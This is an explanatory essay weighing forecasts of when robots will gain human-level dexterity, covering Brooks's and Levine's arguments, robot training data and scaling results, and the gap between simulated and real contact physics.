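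Levine's forecast of 2030 is less firm than it sounds. He settled on five years only after Patel had pressed him several times for a number. Just before that, he had said that fewer than ten years was reasonable if "we're a bit lucky and everything kind of goes as planned". If his five years also assume good luck, his real median is later, because a median has to allow for bad luck too.

### The case for decades

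Brooks has been building humanoids since 1992, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses. He says investors have asked why they should fund Robust.AI when humanoids will take over most jobs in two years, so he too has a commercial interest, in his case in people expecting humanoids to take longer.

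His argument against the humanoid companies has five steps:

1. Humanoids make economic sense only if they can do whatever people do with their hands. Figure's chief executive wants "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". For a single task, a purpose-built machine would usually be better.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force, which today's robots lack.
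3. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them, and which features mattered. Speech systems, for example, first cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephony. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
4. Figure and Tesla plan to train their robots on video of people doing chores. Video shows how hands move but not how hard they press, so the companies are collecting the wrong data.
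5. Robots are also learning the wrong thing, a direct response to each observation, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Brooks bases his dates on how long he thinks new technology takes to develop and spread. In his summer 2026 post *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he allows 10 to 20 years for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, he says, and hardware takes longer. He thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, and predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

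Brooks is less pessimistic about robots in general than these phrases suggest. He thinks the dexterity of robots in everyday use may "improve markedly" over the same ten years without coming close to that of a human hand. He also sees large markets for grippers that handle only fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts. Someone could agree with him about hands and still expect robots to take over much warehouse work early.

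Other roboticists share some of his doubts. Ken Goldberg of Berkeley doubts early dates mainly because robots have so little training data. He proposes that engineers first use conventional methods to make robots useful, so that the robots can collect data as they work. When Quanta Magazine asked why vision-language-action models hadn't solved the problem, Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, cited force as a reason.

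Brooks's argument is weakest where he infers that a robot can't learn a skill from data that leaves out something people rely on. Language models became fluent without experiencing the world beyond text, which Brooks acknowledges surprised him. A sceptic in 2018 could have called text the wrong data, much as Brooks now says of video. A reader raised this objection below his essay, but added that language models had needed an internet's worth of text, and that no comparable supply of data exists for dexterity.

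Within three months of Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence tested the claim about touch fairly directly. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, had proposed a "robot Olympics" of fifteen everyday tasks, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. He picked tasks he thought would be too hard for robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch. Brooks cited two of them in the essay, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

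Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports the results of fine-tuning the company's latest model for these tasks. The robots completed the gold task in three categories and the silver task in the other two. They unlocked a lock with a key, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings. An ordinary vision-language model, fine-tuned without the company's pretraining on robot data, never completed a task.

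Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots of this kind. He had expected that spreading peanut butter would need force feedback and that turning a sock would need many-fingered hands. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, by robotsandstartups, quotes him as saying, "I was wrong on all those counts".

The robots were unreliable, with an average success rate of 52%. They failed with the dress shirt because their gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Physical Intelligence had also trained its model on recordings from robots, so the test is little evidence of whether Figure and Tesla can succeed with video of people.

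Still, the result counts against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. When a reader suggested that slow humanoids might be useful anyway, he answered that speed wasn't the issue and that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." Robots without touch have now learned several tasks that his colleague had chosen as too hard for them. They may still need touch to do such tasks as quickly and reliably as people.

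### Moravec's paradox

Levine and Brooks both invoke the idea, now known as Moravec's paradox, that what is easy for people is hard for robots. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* recounts how the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers already did well at mathematics, chess and IQ tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. Six years later the psychologist Steven Pinker put it more briefly: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

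The usual explanation is evolutionary. As Physical Intelligence puts it, our ancestors had to handle objects every day and rarely had to do calculus. Evolution made people so good at handling objects that they don't notice how difficult it is and can't explain how they do it. A programmer can write down the rules of chess but not how to hold a wet plate, so a machine that depends on programmers' instructions will master chess first.

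This argument for late dates has two gaps. It implies that machines will master reasoning before handling objects, but not by how many years. It also applies mainly to machines that people program by hand, because a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to explain the skill.

Physical Intelligence therefore attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. The web contains plenty of mathematics but almost nothing about how to move an arm to scrub a pan. If that is the obstacle, physical skills should improve quickly once someone collects enough examples. The robot Olympics results fit this prediction, since the model pretrained on robot data needed only a few more hours of recordings, while the model without that pretraining never succeeded.

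The history of AI also fits the data explanation better than the evolutionary one. Neural networks became the leading method for labelling images in 2012, more than a decade before language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened even though sight is an ancient skill and Moravec counted perception among the things computers were bad at. Developers had plenty of labelled pictures to train the networks on, which seems to have mattered more than how long ago sight evolved.

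The evolutionary explanation also fits poorly with the contrast between acrobatics and household skills. At a conference that Fortune (2025) covered, speakers warned that a robot that does backflips may struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Animals ran and jumped long before any of them had hands like ours. If older skills were always harder for machines, robots should have learned to pick up a glass before they learned acrobatics. Variation and contact explain the difference better. Stairs and glasses differ from one home to the next, whereas humanoids, as Brooks points out, perform their stunts on hard floors, with each move optimised for those conditions.

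The paradox is a good reason not to assume that robots are close just because AI is good at mathematics. It doesn't support a forecast of any particular number of decades, and Brooks's forecast doesn't depend on it, because his main argument is about touch.

### The case that AI research sets the date

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, describes what might follow once AI can do most intellectual work. They expect AI to raise output at first by directing human workers. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots.

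This determines when capable robots arrive only if three things are true. First, AI must become able to do most research and engineering before robots become good with their hands, as Moravec's paradox predicts. Second, research and engineering must be able to remove the remaining obstacles, such as weak control software, crude touch sensors and fragile fingers. Third, AI must be able to remove them much faster than people would, for example because thousands of copies can work on them at once.

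GPT-6 Astra's results with a simulated robot are an early sign that general progress in AI carries over to robots, but controlling a robot is very different from designing a better robot hand.

This view gives a date for robots only when combined with a date for AI. Assuming that AGI in non-physical work arrives this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's typical expert gave quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for its arrival. If capable robots followed five years later, their quartiles would be 2044, 2055 and 2070. Someone who expected such AI in 2028 and robots three years later would predict robots in 2031, almost the same as Levine's date.

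That forecaster and Levine would still disagree about which evidence matters. If pretraining on robot data stopped producing improvements, Levine would have to push his date back. The other forecaster might keep the same date in that case, but would change it if AI's progress in engineering stalled.

The length of the delay depends on how much of the remaining work is physical. Suppose human researchers would need T years, of which a fraction f goes into building and testing things, and AI speeds up only the rest, by a factor s. The time needed is then

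T × (f + (1 − f)/s)

If the work would otherwise take 20 years and AI makes the non-physical part 100 times faster, it takes about 10 years when half of it is physical and about 4 years when a fifth is. Speeding up the non-physical part further would hardly help in either case. The physical part could also take less time, since better researchers might need fewer experiments and AI could direct many people to run them in parallel.

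It probably can't shrink to nothing. Patel asked whether very advanced AI could learn new physical skills entirely in simulation. Levine answered that an AI system can rehearse using experience it creates for itself but can't learn anything new about the world that way, so the information has to come from outside. Brooks's point about touch is an example. If nobody has recorded what fingers feel, someone has to build the sensors and make the recordings, however capable the AI that analyses them.

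Levine also hopes that learning to act in the physical world will make AI better at everything else. If AI needed physical experience to become a good engineer, capable robots would have to exist before AI engineers did, so AI engineers couldn't be the source of the first ones. AI's success in mathematics shows that abstract work doesn't require physical experience, but designing machines might.

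### The record of past forecasts

Everyone in this debate has to explain the precedent of self-driving cars. In 1987, Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. Google launched its self-driving project in 2009. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late.

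Driverless taxis did arrive, though. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran the first regular service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. It suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and General Motors closed it in December 2024.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has led since then. In August 2025 it had an estimated 1,800 cars in five metropolitan areas, 800 of them in San Francisco. By summer 2026, according to Brooks, it had a licence for about 4,000 in San Francisco and was on course to double its US cities to ten by the end of the year. It had also pulled back from freeway driving in May after several safety incidents.

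Waymo's cars still need human help. When the power failed in much of San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. But they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked the streets.

For Brooks, this history shows how far executives' dates can be from reality, and how much harder it is to serve a whole country than a few dozen satisfied customers. Levine gives three reasons to expect robots to move faster than cars did:

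- Developers in 2009 had no perception software that worked reliably in new places, and now they do.
- Today's models have some common sense. They can guess what happens on a slippery floor without falling on one.
- A household robot can make a mistake, correct it and learn from it, whereas a car's mistakes may kill someone.

The last of these arguments is convincing for washing dishes but not for lifting a frail person out of bed. People who expect AI to take over research can also point out that human engineers did the work between 2009 and the first services. AI engineers might have been faster, but they would still have needed permits and cars.

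Brooks, a sceptic, has documented his forecasts unusually well. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. Most are predictions that something will happen no earlier than a given year.

| Brooks's 2018 prediction | His date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi service in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something close to it, with remote human help |
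| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo heading for ten |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps | Not before 2026 | None, according to Brooks |
| Robots in use that carry a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration, according to Brooks |
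| Robots that physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task, according to Brooks |

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That record is impressive, given how many people called him a pessimist in 2018. But a "not before" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so "not before 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2100. His record is therefore good evidence that he can spot dates that are too early, but much weaker evidence that robot hands will take decades to reach human level.

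His clearest miss was being too pessimistic about self-driving cars. He says Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like what he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest, and it came eight years sooner. He argues that it doesn't count, because people assist the cars remotely. That objection is fair if the question is whether cars can drive with no human help at all, but he was wrong about when a passenger could order a car with nobody at the wheel.

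Driverless taxis came later than the executives had promised and earlier than Brooks expected. If robots follow the same pattern, they will arrive between the companies' dates and his, but one precedent is weak evidence. Brooks has underestimated the growth of complex hardware before. He says he did not foresee that SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches by 38% a year for eight years.

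He gave both an earliest and a latest date for only one prediction about hands, 2030 and 2040. Those dates are also earlier than his recent essays suggest, and he added "I hope!" to the later one. Since then he has seen very slow progress in jointed hands, which learning methods have failed to speed up.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down largely to four practical questions.

| | Within a few years | Decades for human-level hands | Soon after AI can do research |
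|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Useful robots will collect what is missing as they work | Video leaves out touch and force, so more of it won't be enough | AI will find ways to learn from less data, or organise the collection of more |
| **Simulation** | Becomes useful once a model has learned enough from real data | Current training neglects the forces and inertia of real bodies | AI can build better simulators but still needs measurements from the real world |
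| **Hands** | Cameras and simple grippers can do a great deal | Human-level skill needs new hands with a rich sense of touch | Better hands are an engineering problem that AI can help solve |
| **Production** | Demand and scale will keep lowering prices | New hardware takes decades to spread | People directed by AI, and later robots, will build more robots |

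## Whether robots can get enough training data

Goldberg doubts the forecasts that give early dates because robots have so little data to learn from, while Levine expects working robots to collect the missing data. Since they made those arguments in 2025, the largest datasets have grown about a hundredfold, mainly because companies started recording people instead of robots. Robots have improved as companies have made more of these recordings. But robots may learn much more from them about how hands move than about what happens to the objects the hands touch.

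### What the web leaves out

A language model learns from the same kind of data it has to produce, which is text. A robot has to produce motor commands, and a video of someone buttering toast contains none. The video also doesn't record force, as Brooks points out, so a robot that copied the visible movement perfectly could still tear the bread.

Even a complete record of a person's muscle activity would have to be translated for a robot, because a robot has different joints, motors and fingers. The same commands can also move two different robot arms to different positions.

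Developers therefore have to make most of their data themselves. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review contrasts the 15 trillion tokens behind Meta's Llama 3 language model with Open X-Embodiment, a pooled robot dataset of about one million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. DROID, another robot dataset, has 92,000 episodes but covers only 86 tasks.

### Ways to record physical skill

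Teleoperation gives the closest match between the recording and the robot, because the computer stores the commands that moved the motors, but it is slow. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares it to puppetry, with an operator choosing every motion of a task such as folding a towel, over and over. Each operator needs a robot and usually can't feel what it is touching. Generalist says that this missing sense of touch, along with delays and a poor view, makes the recorded movements slower and less fluid. The largest open dataset of two-armed tabletop work has just over 720 hours, according to topicqueue in *Long live World Action Models*.

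Handheld and wearable grippers let people record training data without a robot. A person does the job using pincers that carry cameras and sensors. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes Generalist's version, which the company calls "data hands". The person can feel the object and work at a natural speed. But the recordings include only what a pair of pincers can do, and the robot's arm may not reach everywhere the person's did.

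*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings by November 2025. The collection had grown to more than 500,000 hours by April 2026. Generalist says its base models learned from people wearing devices and from no robot data, although Epoch AI describes the collection as robot interaction data.

First-person video is cheaper still. People wear head-mounted cameras while they cook, tidy or assemble things with their bare hands. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* mentions an open design for a recording headset whose parts cost less than $200. Software then estimates where the hands were in each frame and turns their movements into approximate robot commands. These estimates are least reliable when an object hides the fingers, which often happens when people handle things.

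Existing web video is harder to use. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, by Goldberg's count, but he doesn't expect anyone to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. *ZEGO* (2026), a project that searches web video for usable clips, notes that general collections rarely stay in a first-person view or show hands working without interruption. Companies have mostly commissioned new recordings instead.

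Robots already in commercial use can record their own work for little more than the cost of storing the data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. But such data covers only the job the robot already does, such as sorting parcels. Most factory robots repeat the same motion so exactly that a general-purpose model would learn very little from their recordings, and Goldberg says their owners save hardly any of them.

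A robot can also learn from its own trials, as in the RECAP method. These trials show the consequences of the robot's own mistakes, which recordings of skilled people don't. Learning from trials can make a robot faster than the people who taught it. Generalist used learning from experience, among other methods, to cut the time its robot takes to fold a box from about 34 seconds to 12. But each trial takes up a real robot, and if the robot never succeeds at a task, it has no successful trials to learn from.

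The table compares datasets of each kind except robots' own trials. The last column shows how long each dataset would take to play back nonstop.

| Dataset | Method | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct 2-Bimanual YAM (open) | Teleoperation | 720 | 0.1 |
| Ego4D (research) | First-person video | 3,670 | 0.4 |
| π0's training data | Mostly teleoperation | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
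| Ambi Robotics | Working robots | 190,000 | 22 |
| Being-H0.7 | First-person video | 200,000 | 23 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Wearable grippers | 500,000 | 57 |
| DYNA-2, August 2026 | First-person video | 1,000,000 | 114 |

Data suppliers have grown as well. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which became known for supplying data for language models, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in 2025.

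### The 100,000-year calculation

Goldberg reaches his figure in three steps:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that train a large vision-language model.
2. The largest teleoperated dataset that anyone had reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings, and many operators working in parallel took a little under a year to make it.
3. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as a language model's would take 100,000 years to collect.

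The Llama 3 figure supports the first step. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, and someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 89,000 years to finish.

Goldberg uses the number to argue that collecting data by teleoperation alone won't produce general-purpose robots soon. He isn't predicting that they will take that long, and he expects learning from data to produce them eventually.

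The rate in the third step was out of date within months. In November 2025 Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data, or about 877 million hours, would take about 1,700 years. DYNA-2's million hours reduce the gap from 100,000:1 to less than 900:1, if an hour of human video is as useful as an hour of robot data.

Researchers disagree about how much human video it takes to match an hour of robot data. topicqueue reports that the HumanNet project needed 1,000 hours of first-person video to match 100 hours of robot data. At that ratio, DYNA-2's dataset is worth about 11 years of robot data, and the gap is closer to 9,000 to 1. But *HumanScale* (2026) compared equal amounts of the two kinds of data, up to 5,000 hours, and concluded that human video can be the better choice for pretraining. The answer probably depends on how varied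 each dataset is, since a thousand hours recorded in many different kitchens may well teach a robot more than the same amount from one laboratory.

It is also unclear whether an hour of robot data is comparable to an hour of reading. An hour of reading covers about 19,000 tokens. A robot with two seven-jointed arms that receives 50 commands a second produces about 2.5 million numbers in an hour, over a hundred times as many, and its cameras add far more. But most of those numbers barely differ from the ones before them, and the thousandth recording of the same towel adds little to the first hundred. The number of different situations would be a better measure than hours, but there is no agreed way to count them.

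Robots may also not need as much data as the newest language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 model that first made the technology commercially useful, on about 300 billion tokens, or 1,800 years of reading. People learn physical skills from far less data. A 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours, and DYNA-2's dataset is more than eight times as long. But people also have a sense of touch, a brain that evolved to learn such skills, and the freedom to try things for themselves. The comparison therefore shows that this much experience can be enough for a person, but not that it is enough for today's training methods.

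Finally, a vision-language-action model has already been trained on the 100,000 years of reading, so robots don't start from nothing. The robot Olympics results suggest that web data can't fully replace robot data, but the shortfall is smaller than Goldberg's calculation implies, and nobody knows how much smaller.

### From hours to fleets

Suppose robots really do need 877 million hours, and that each one works ten hours a day and saves everything it records.

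| Robots at work | Hours recorded per day | Time to reach 877 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 24 years |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 2.4 years |
| 1 million | 10 million | 3 months |

Part of the dispute about data is therefore about how many robots there will be. Using the same arithmetic, someone who expects a million robots at work by 2030 has little reason to worry about hours of data, while someone who expects 10,000 can reasonably say the shortage will be a problem for decades.

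Getting started is difficult because nobody will buy a million robots that don't yet work. Goldberg suggests beginning with jobs such as sorting parcels, where the objects vary but the task and surroundings don't, and using "good old-fashioned engineering" to make the robots reliable. By this he means separate modules, built on geometry and physics, that engineers can test and repair one at a time. The robots could then move on to related skills. Ambi's machines went from sorting parcels to stacking them, though people still have to help a few times an hour when a machine drops one. Levine's flywheel is similar but relies more on a general model from the beginning.

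A large fleet also doesn't guarantee useful data. A million parcel-sorting robots would reach 877 million hours of data in three months, but none of it would show how to wash dishes.

People could also collect the data, if human video is a good enough substitute. A million workers wearing headsets for ten hours a day would also take three months, and the parts for the headsets would cost less than $200 million. At an assumed $10 per recorded hour, the whole collection would cost about $8.8 billion, roughly half of what companies working on AI for physical machines raised in the first nine months of 2025. An industry of this size can therefore afford to collect the hours even before many robots are in use, but it is still unclear how much robots learn from them.

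### What more data has bought so far

A scaling law describes how a model improves as its data, size or computing power grows. Generalist fitted its results with the formula

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the model's error in predicting the next movement, and D_c and α are constants that differ from task to task. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%, and the next 21% would again take ten times as much. Progress under such a law is predictable, but each step costs far more than the one before.

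To find the law, Generalist pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of data and fine-tuned them on the same 16 sets of tasks, which ranged from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced the error on every set. It also raised success rates on real robots, in trials where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching. The gains from pretraining were large with only 5.6 hours of recordings of the task itself, but the best results, with success rates of up to 99%, required more than 550 hours of such recordings.

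Generalist's model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while its versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the recordings mattered more than their number. *ZEGO* notes that variety also helped in studies that pooled data from many robots, where a wider range of places and objects made robots better at handling new ones.

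Five months later Generalist released GEN-1 and reported average success rates of 19% for robots without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. Those averages match the results for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. It also differed from GEN-0 in its training methods and in how it runs on the robot, so the improvement can't be attributed to more data alone. The company says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

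*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, released by Generalist in August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a new task after seeing a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After a few steps of training on five minutes of recordings per task, the average rose to 83%. The tasks were short and simple, and neither rate is close to what a customer would accept. But five minutes is very little compared with the hundreds of hours behind GEN-0's best results, and the amount of data needed per task determines how quickly a robot can take on new work.

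The largest test of human video comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), whose robots already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. The company pretrained its DYNA-2 model on four amounts of first-person video and no robot data. It then gave every version the same robot training and tested them all on 14 tasks. topicqueue lists the average scores:

| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
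| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

Each tenfold increase added 11 points on average. If that rate continued, the 10 million hours that Dyna envisions would bring the average score to about 64%, and Goldberg's 100,000 years, or 877 million hours, would bring it to about 85%. This extrapolation is very crude, since the last increase added only 8 points and no score can pass 100%. But on this trend, even 100,000 years of human video wouldn't be enough on its own to produce reliable robots.

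Individual tasks behaved quite differently from the average. Turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours, then jumped to 90% at a million. A forecaster who saw only the first three results would have seen no progress. Failure at a task today is therefore weak evidence that success is decades away. Most of the other tasks can't have jumped in the same way, though, or the average would have risen much further.

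Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests itself and has not released the model. Other groups have found the same trend over smaller ranges of data. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) varied only the amount of human video, in five steps from zero to 7,831 hours, and performance on four real tasks improved at every step. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) found steady gains up to 53,000 hours while holding the robot data constant. Its model scored 97.5 on tasks it had seen in training, but only 72.4 on new ones.

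Human video can also help robots with many-jointed hands. *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of human video and found that a model's prediction error on it was a good guide to how well the model would later control a real robot. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000. EgoScale also needed about 50 hours of recordings of people working in gloves, with cameras positioned like the robot's, but only about four hours of robot data. The robot's hand closely resembled a human hand, which probably made the transfer easier.

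*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) notes that other attempts to pretrain on first-person video brought limited or inconsistent improvements in new situations, so success seems to depend on the training method as well as the hours of video.

### Good hands, wrong paper

Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, found a limit that may not show up in average success rates. They trained video models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of video of people handling objects. Each model received a starting image and a record of how the person then moved, and had to predict the next frames. They measured how closely the predicted hands and objects overlapped with the real ones on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, though their method could detect a match of at most about 0.9.

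The models learned to draw hands well but objects badly. In one example, the hands are almost exactly where they should be, while the paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout. To estimate how far more data could help, Dong and colleagues fitted the scores with the curve

S(D) = S∞ − cD^(−α)

where S∞ is the score that the model approaches as the amount of data D grows without limit. For the best-studied model, the ceiling was 0.80 for hands and only 0.565 for objects. The model had already reached 93% of its object ceiling at 30,000 hours, so more video of the same kind could add little.

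A model four times as large raised the ceiling for objects by 0.034. At that rate, matching the ceiling for hands would take about six more quadruplings, or a model roughly 4,000 times as large. Changing the training method to concentrate on moving objects raised the score at 30,000 hours slightly, from 0.527 to 0.546.

Dong and colleagues suggest two causes. How an object responds depends on its weight, friction and stiffness, which a single image doesn't fully reveal, and the hand covers the point of contact just when it matters. They write that "contacts and forces are never visible." This is the best evidence so far for Brooks's claim that companies training on video are collecting the wrong data.

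The estimated ceilings don't settle whether robots can get enough training data, because predicting the future from one image is harder than acting with a camera running. A robot that misjudges how a towel will fall can look at the towel and try again, which may be why DYNA-2 improved well beyond 30,000 hours. The camera helps less when a mistake is over before the robot can see it, as when a wet glass slips or a plastic clip snaps. The estimates also come from only 150 test clips and depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond the measured range.

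### Results that would change the forecasts

Dates like Levine's would become more plausible if Dyna's next model, trained on ten million hours of human video and with the same robot training, raised the average on the same 14 tasks by another 10 points or more. A gain of one or two points would suggest that adding more video no longer helps much, and companies would have to go back to slower and more expensive kinds of data. Replication by an outside laboratory would be stronger evidence than either result. Outside laboratories can already do part of this, because 27 of the 39 tasks in a separate Dyna test come from a public dataset.

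Researchers could test Brooks's argument by training two copies of a model on the same hours of work, one with video alone and one with recordings of force and contact as well, and then comparing them on tasks such as fastening clips or peeling fruit. If the video-only copy caught up as the hours increased, Brooks would lose his main reason for expecting the shortage to last decades. If a small amount of touch data improved performance more than a large amount of video, how long the shortage lasted would depend on how soon someone could put good touch sensors on thousands of hands.

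Goldberg should become more optimistic if a robot trained mainly on recordings of people worked for months in many different places without his engineered modules. Levine's flywheel depends on experience at one job helping robots with the next, so he should become less optimistic if robots that had been at work for a year or two were improving only at the jobs they already did.

For forecasters who think AI research determines the date, the most useful figure to track is how much data a robot needs to learn a new task. Generalist reports that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. If AI systems start finding savings that large by themselves, 877 million hours will no longer be a meaningful target. But if the savings come only from larger collections of recordings, faster AI research will bring the date forward much less.

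## Whether skills learned in simulation work on real robots

Simulation could make much of the argument about data irrelevant, because virtual robots need no operators or repairs. If skills learned in simulation always worked on real robots, a company short of data could buy more computing time.

Walking and flying skills learned in simulation carry over well to real robots, but hand skills carry over unevenly. In 2026 tests of hand skills, some simulation-trained robots succeeded almost every time, while others dropped the object after a turn or two.

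### How a simulator works and where it errs

A simulator stores the position and velocity of every object and robot joint, and updates them in steps of a few milliseconds or less. For a single object of mass m, each step looks like this:

v(t + h) = v(t) + h × (F + C) / m

x(t + h) = x(t) + h × v(t + h)

Here x is the object's position, v its velocity and h the length of the step. F covers forces that are easy to calculate, such as gravity, and C is the force from contact with other objects.

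C is the difficult part because it depends on the motion it helps to determine. How hard a table pushes up on a cup depends on where the cup would otherwise go. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explain how many widely used simulators handle this. For two surfaces separated by a distance d, with a force N pushing them apart, the simulator requires

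d ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, d × N = 0

The surfaces can't overlap or pull on each other, and they push only when they touch. Friction can be at most μN, where N is the force pressing the surfaces together and the coefficient μ is higher for rougher pairs. If that is enough to prevent sliding, the surfaces stick. Otherwise they slide, and friction opposes the motion at its maximum. The solver computes forces that meet all these conditions, so nobody has to specify in advance whether a finger will stick, slip or let go.

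Sometimes several answers meet the conditions. When a four-legged table stands on a rigid floor, for example, the conditions don't determine how much weight each leg carries, so the answer depends on the solver. This hardly matters for a table, but five fingers gripping a cube can produce the same ambiguity, and a robot that relies on touch may then learn to expect pressures that would never occur on a real hand.

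Contact and friction are slow to compute exactly, so simulators use approximations. *CLASH* (2026) describes one that simplifies the friction rule and can make friction act in slightly the wrong direction. Another lets objects sink into each other a little and then pushes them apart. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compares the common methods and finds that some approximations "can severely widen the reality gap".

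*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many other simulation errors. Most simulators model objects as rigid, although cloth bends and rubber fingertips flatten. Simulated motors usually respond instantly, whereas real ones lag, have play in their gears and weaken as the battery runs down. If an arm moves at half a metre per second, a 20-millisecond delay that the simulator leaves out puts the real arm 1 cm from where it would be in simulation. Simulated camera images often leave out lens flare and other distortions.

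A policy can also learn to exploit these errors. ByteDance's *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) warns that policies controlling simulated hands often learn unstable two-finger pinches that work only because the simulated friction is unrealistic.

### The same error in a walk and in a grasp

Suppose a simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.6 when the real value is 0.4, and places everything 5 mm from its true position.

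A walking robot might push sideways on the floor with at most a fifth of the force that presses its feet down. It then needs a friction coefficient of only 0.2, so it won't slip at either value. A foot landing 5 mm off target also doesn't matter on a flat floor, and the robot can correct its course with the next step.

Now suppose the robot has to lift a 300-gram glass between two fingers. Friction at the two fingers has to support the whole weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

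N = mg / (2μ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the simulator this comes to 2.5 newtons, and the policy learns to use 2.9 to be safe. The real glass needs 3.7. It slides about 1 cm in the first tenth of a second and 9 cm in three tenths, which leaves the robot very little time to react.

The position error is just as harmful. If the gripper opens to 80 mm and the glass is 74 mm wide, the gripper has 3 mm to spare on each side, so a 5 mm error will bring one finger down on the rim.

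Walking can fail too, since a robot that needs a friction coefficient of 0.2 will fall on ice. But most floors are hard and similar to one another, whereas a robot's hand may have to handle a wet plate, a paper cup and a sock within a minute. Squeezing everything harder would stop a glass from slipping but would crush the paper cup.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the inaccuracy of a simulator from the loss of performance it causes. For a policy π, the loss is

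gap(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the policy's average score in each setting. A policy that tolerates errors can have a small gap even if the simulator is inaccurate. Developers can therefore improve the simulator, make the policy more tolerant, or do both.

ByteDance's researchers pressed on the fingertips of a real robot hand and recorded the motor current and the contact force. The two rose in proportion, so the researchers could convert current into the joint forces that the policy had learned to use in simulation. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends finding remaining errors by sending the same commands to the real and simulated robots and comparing how they move.

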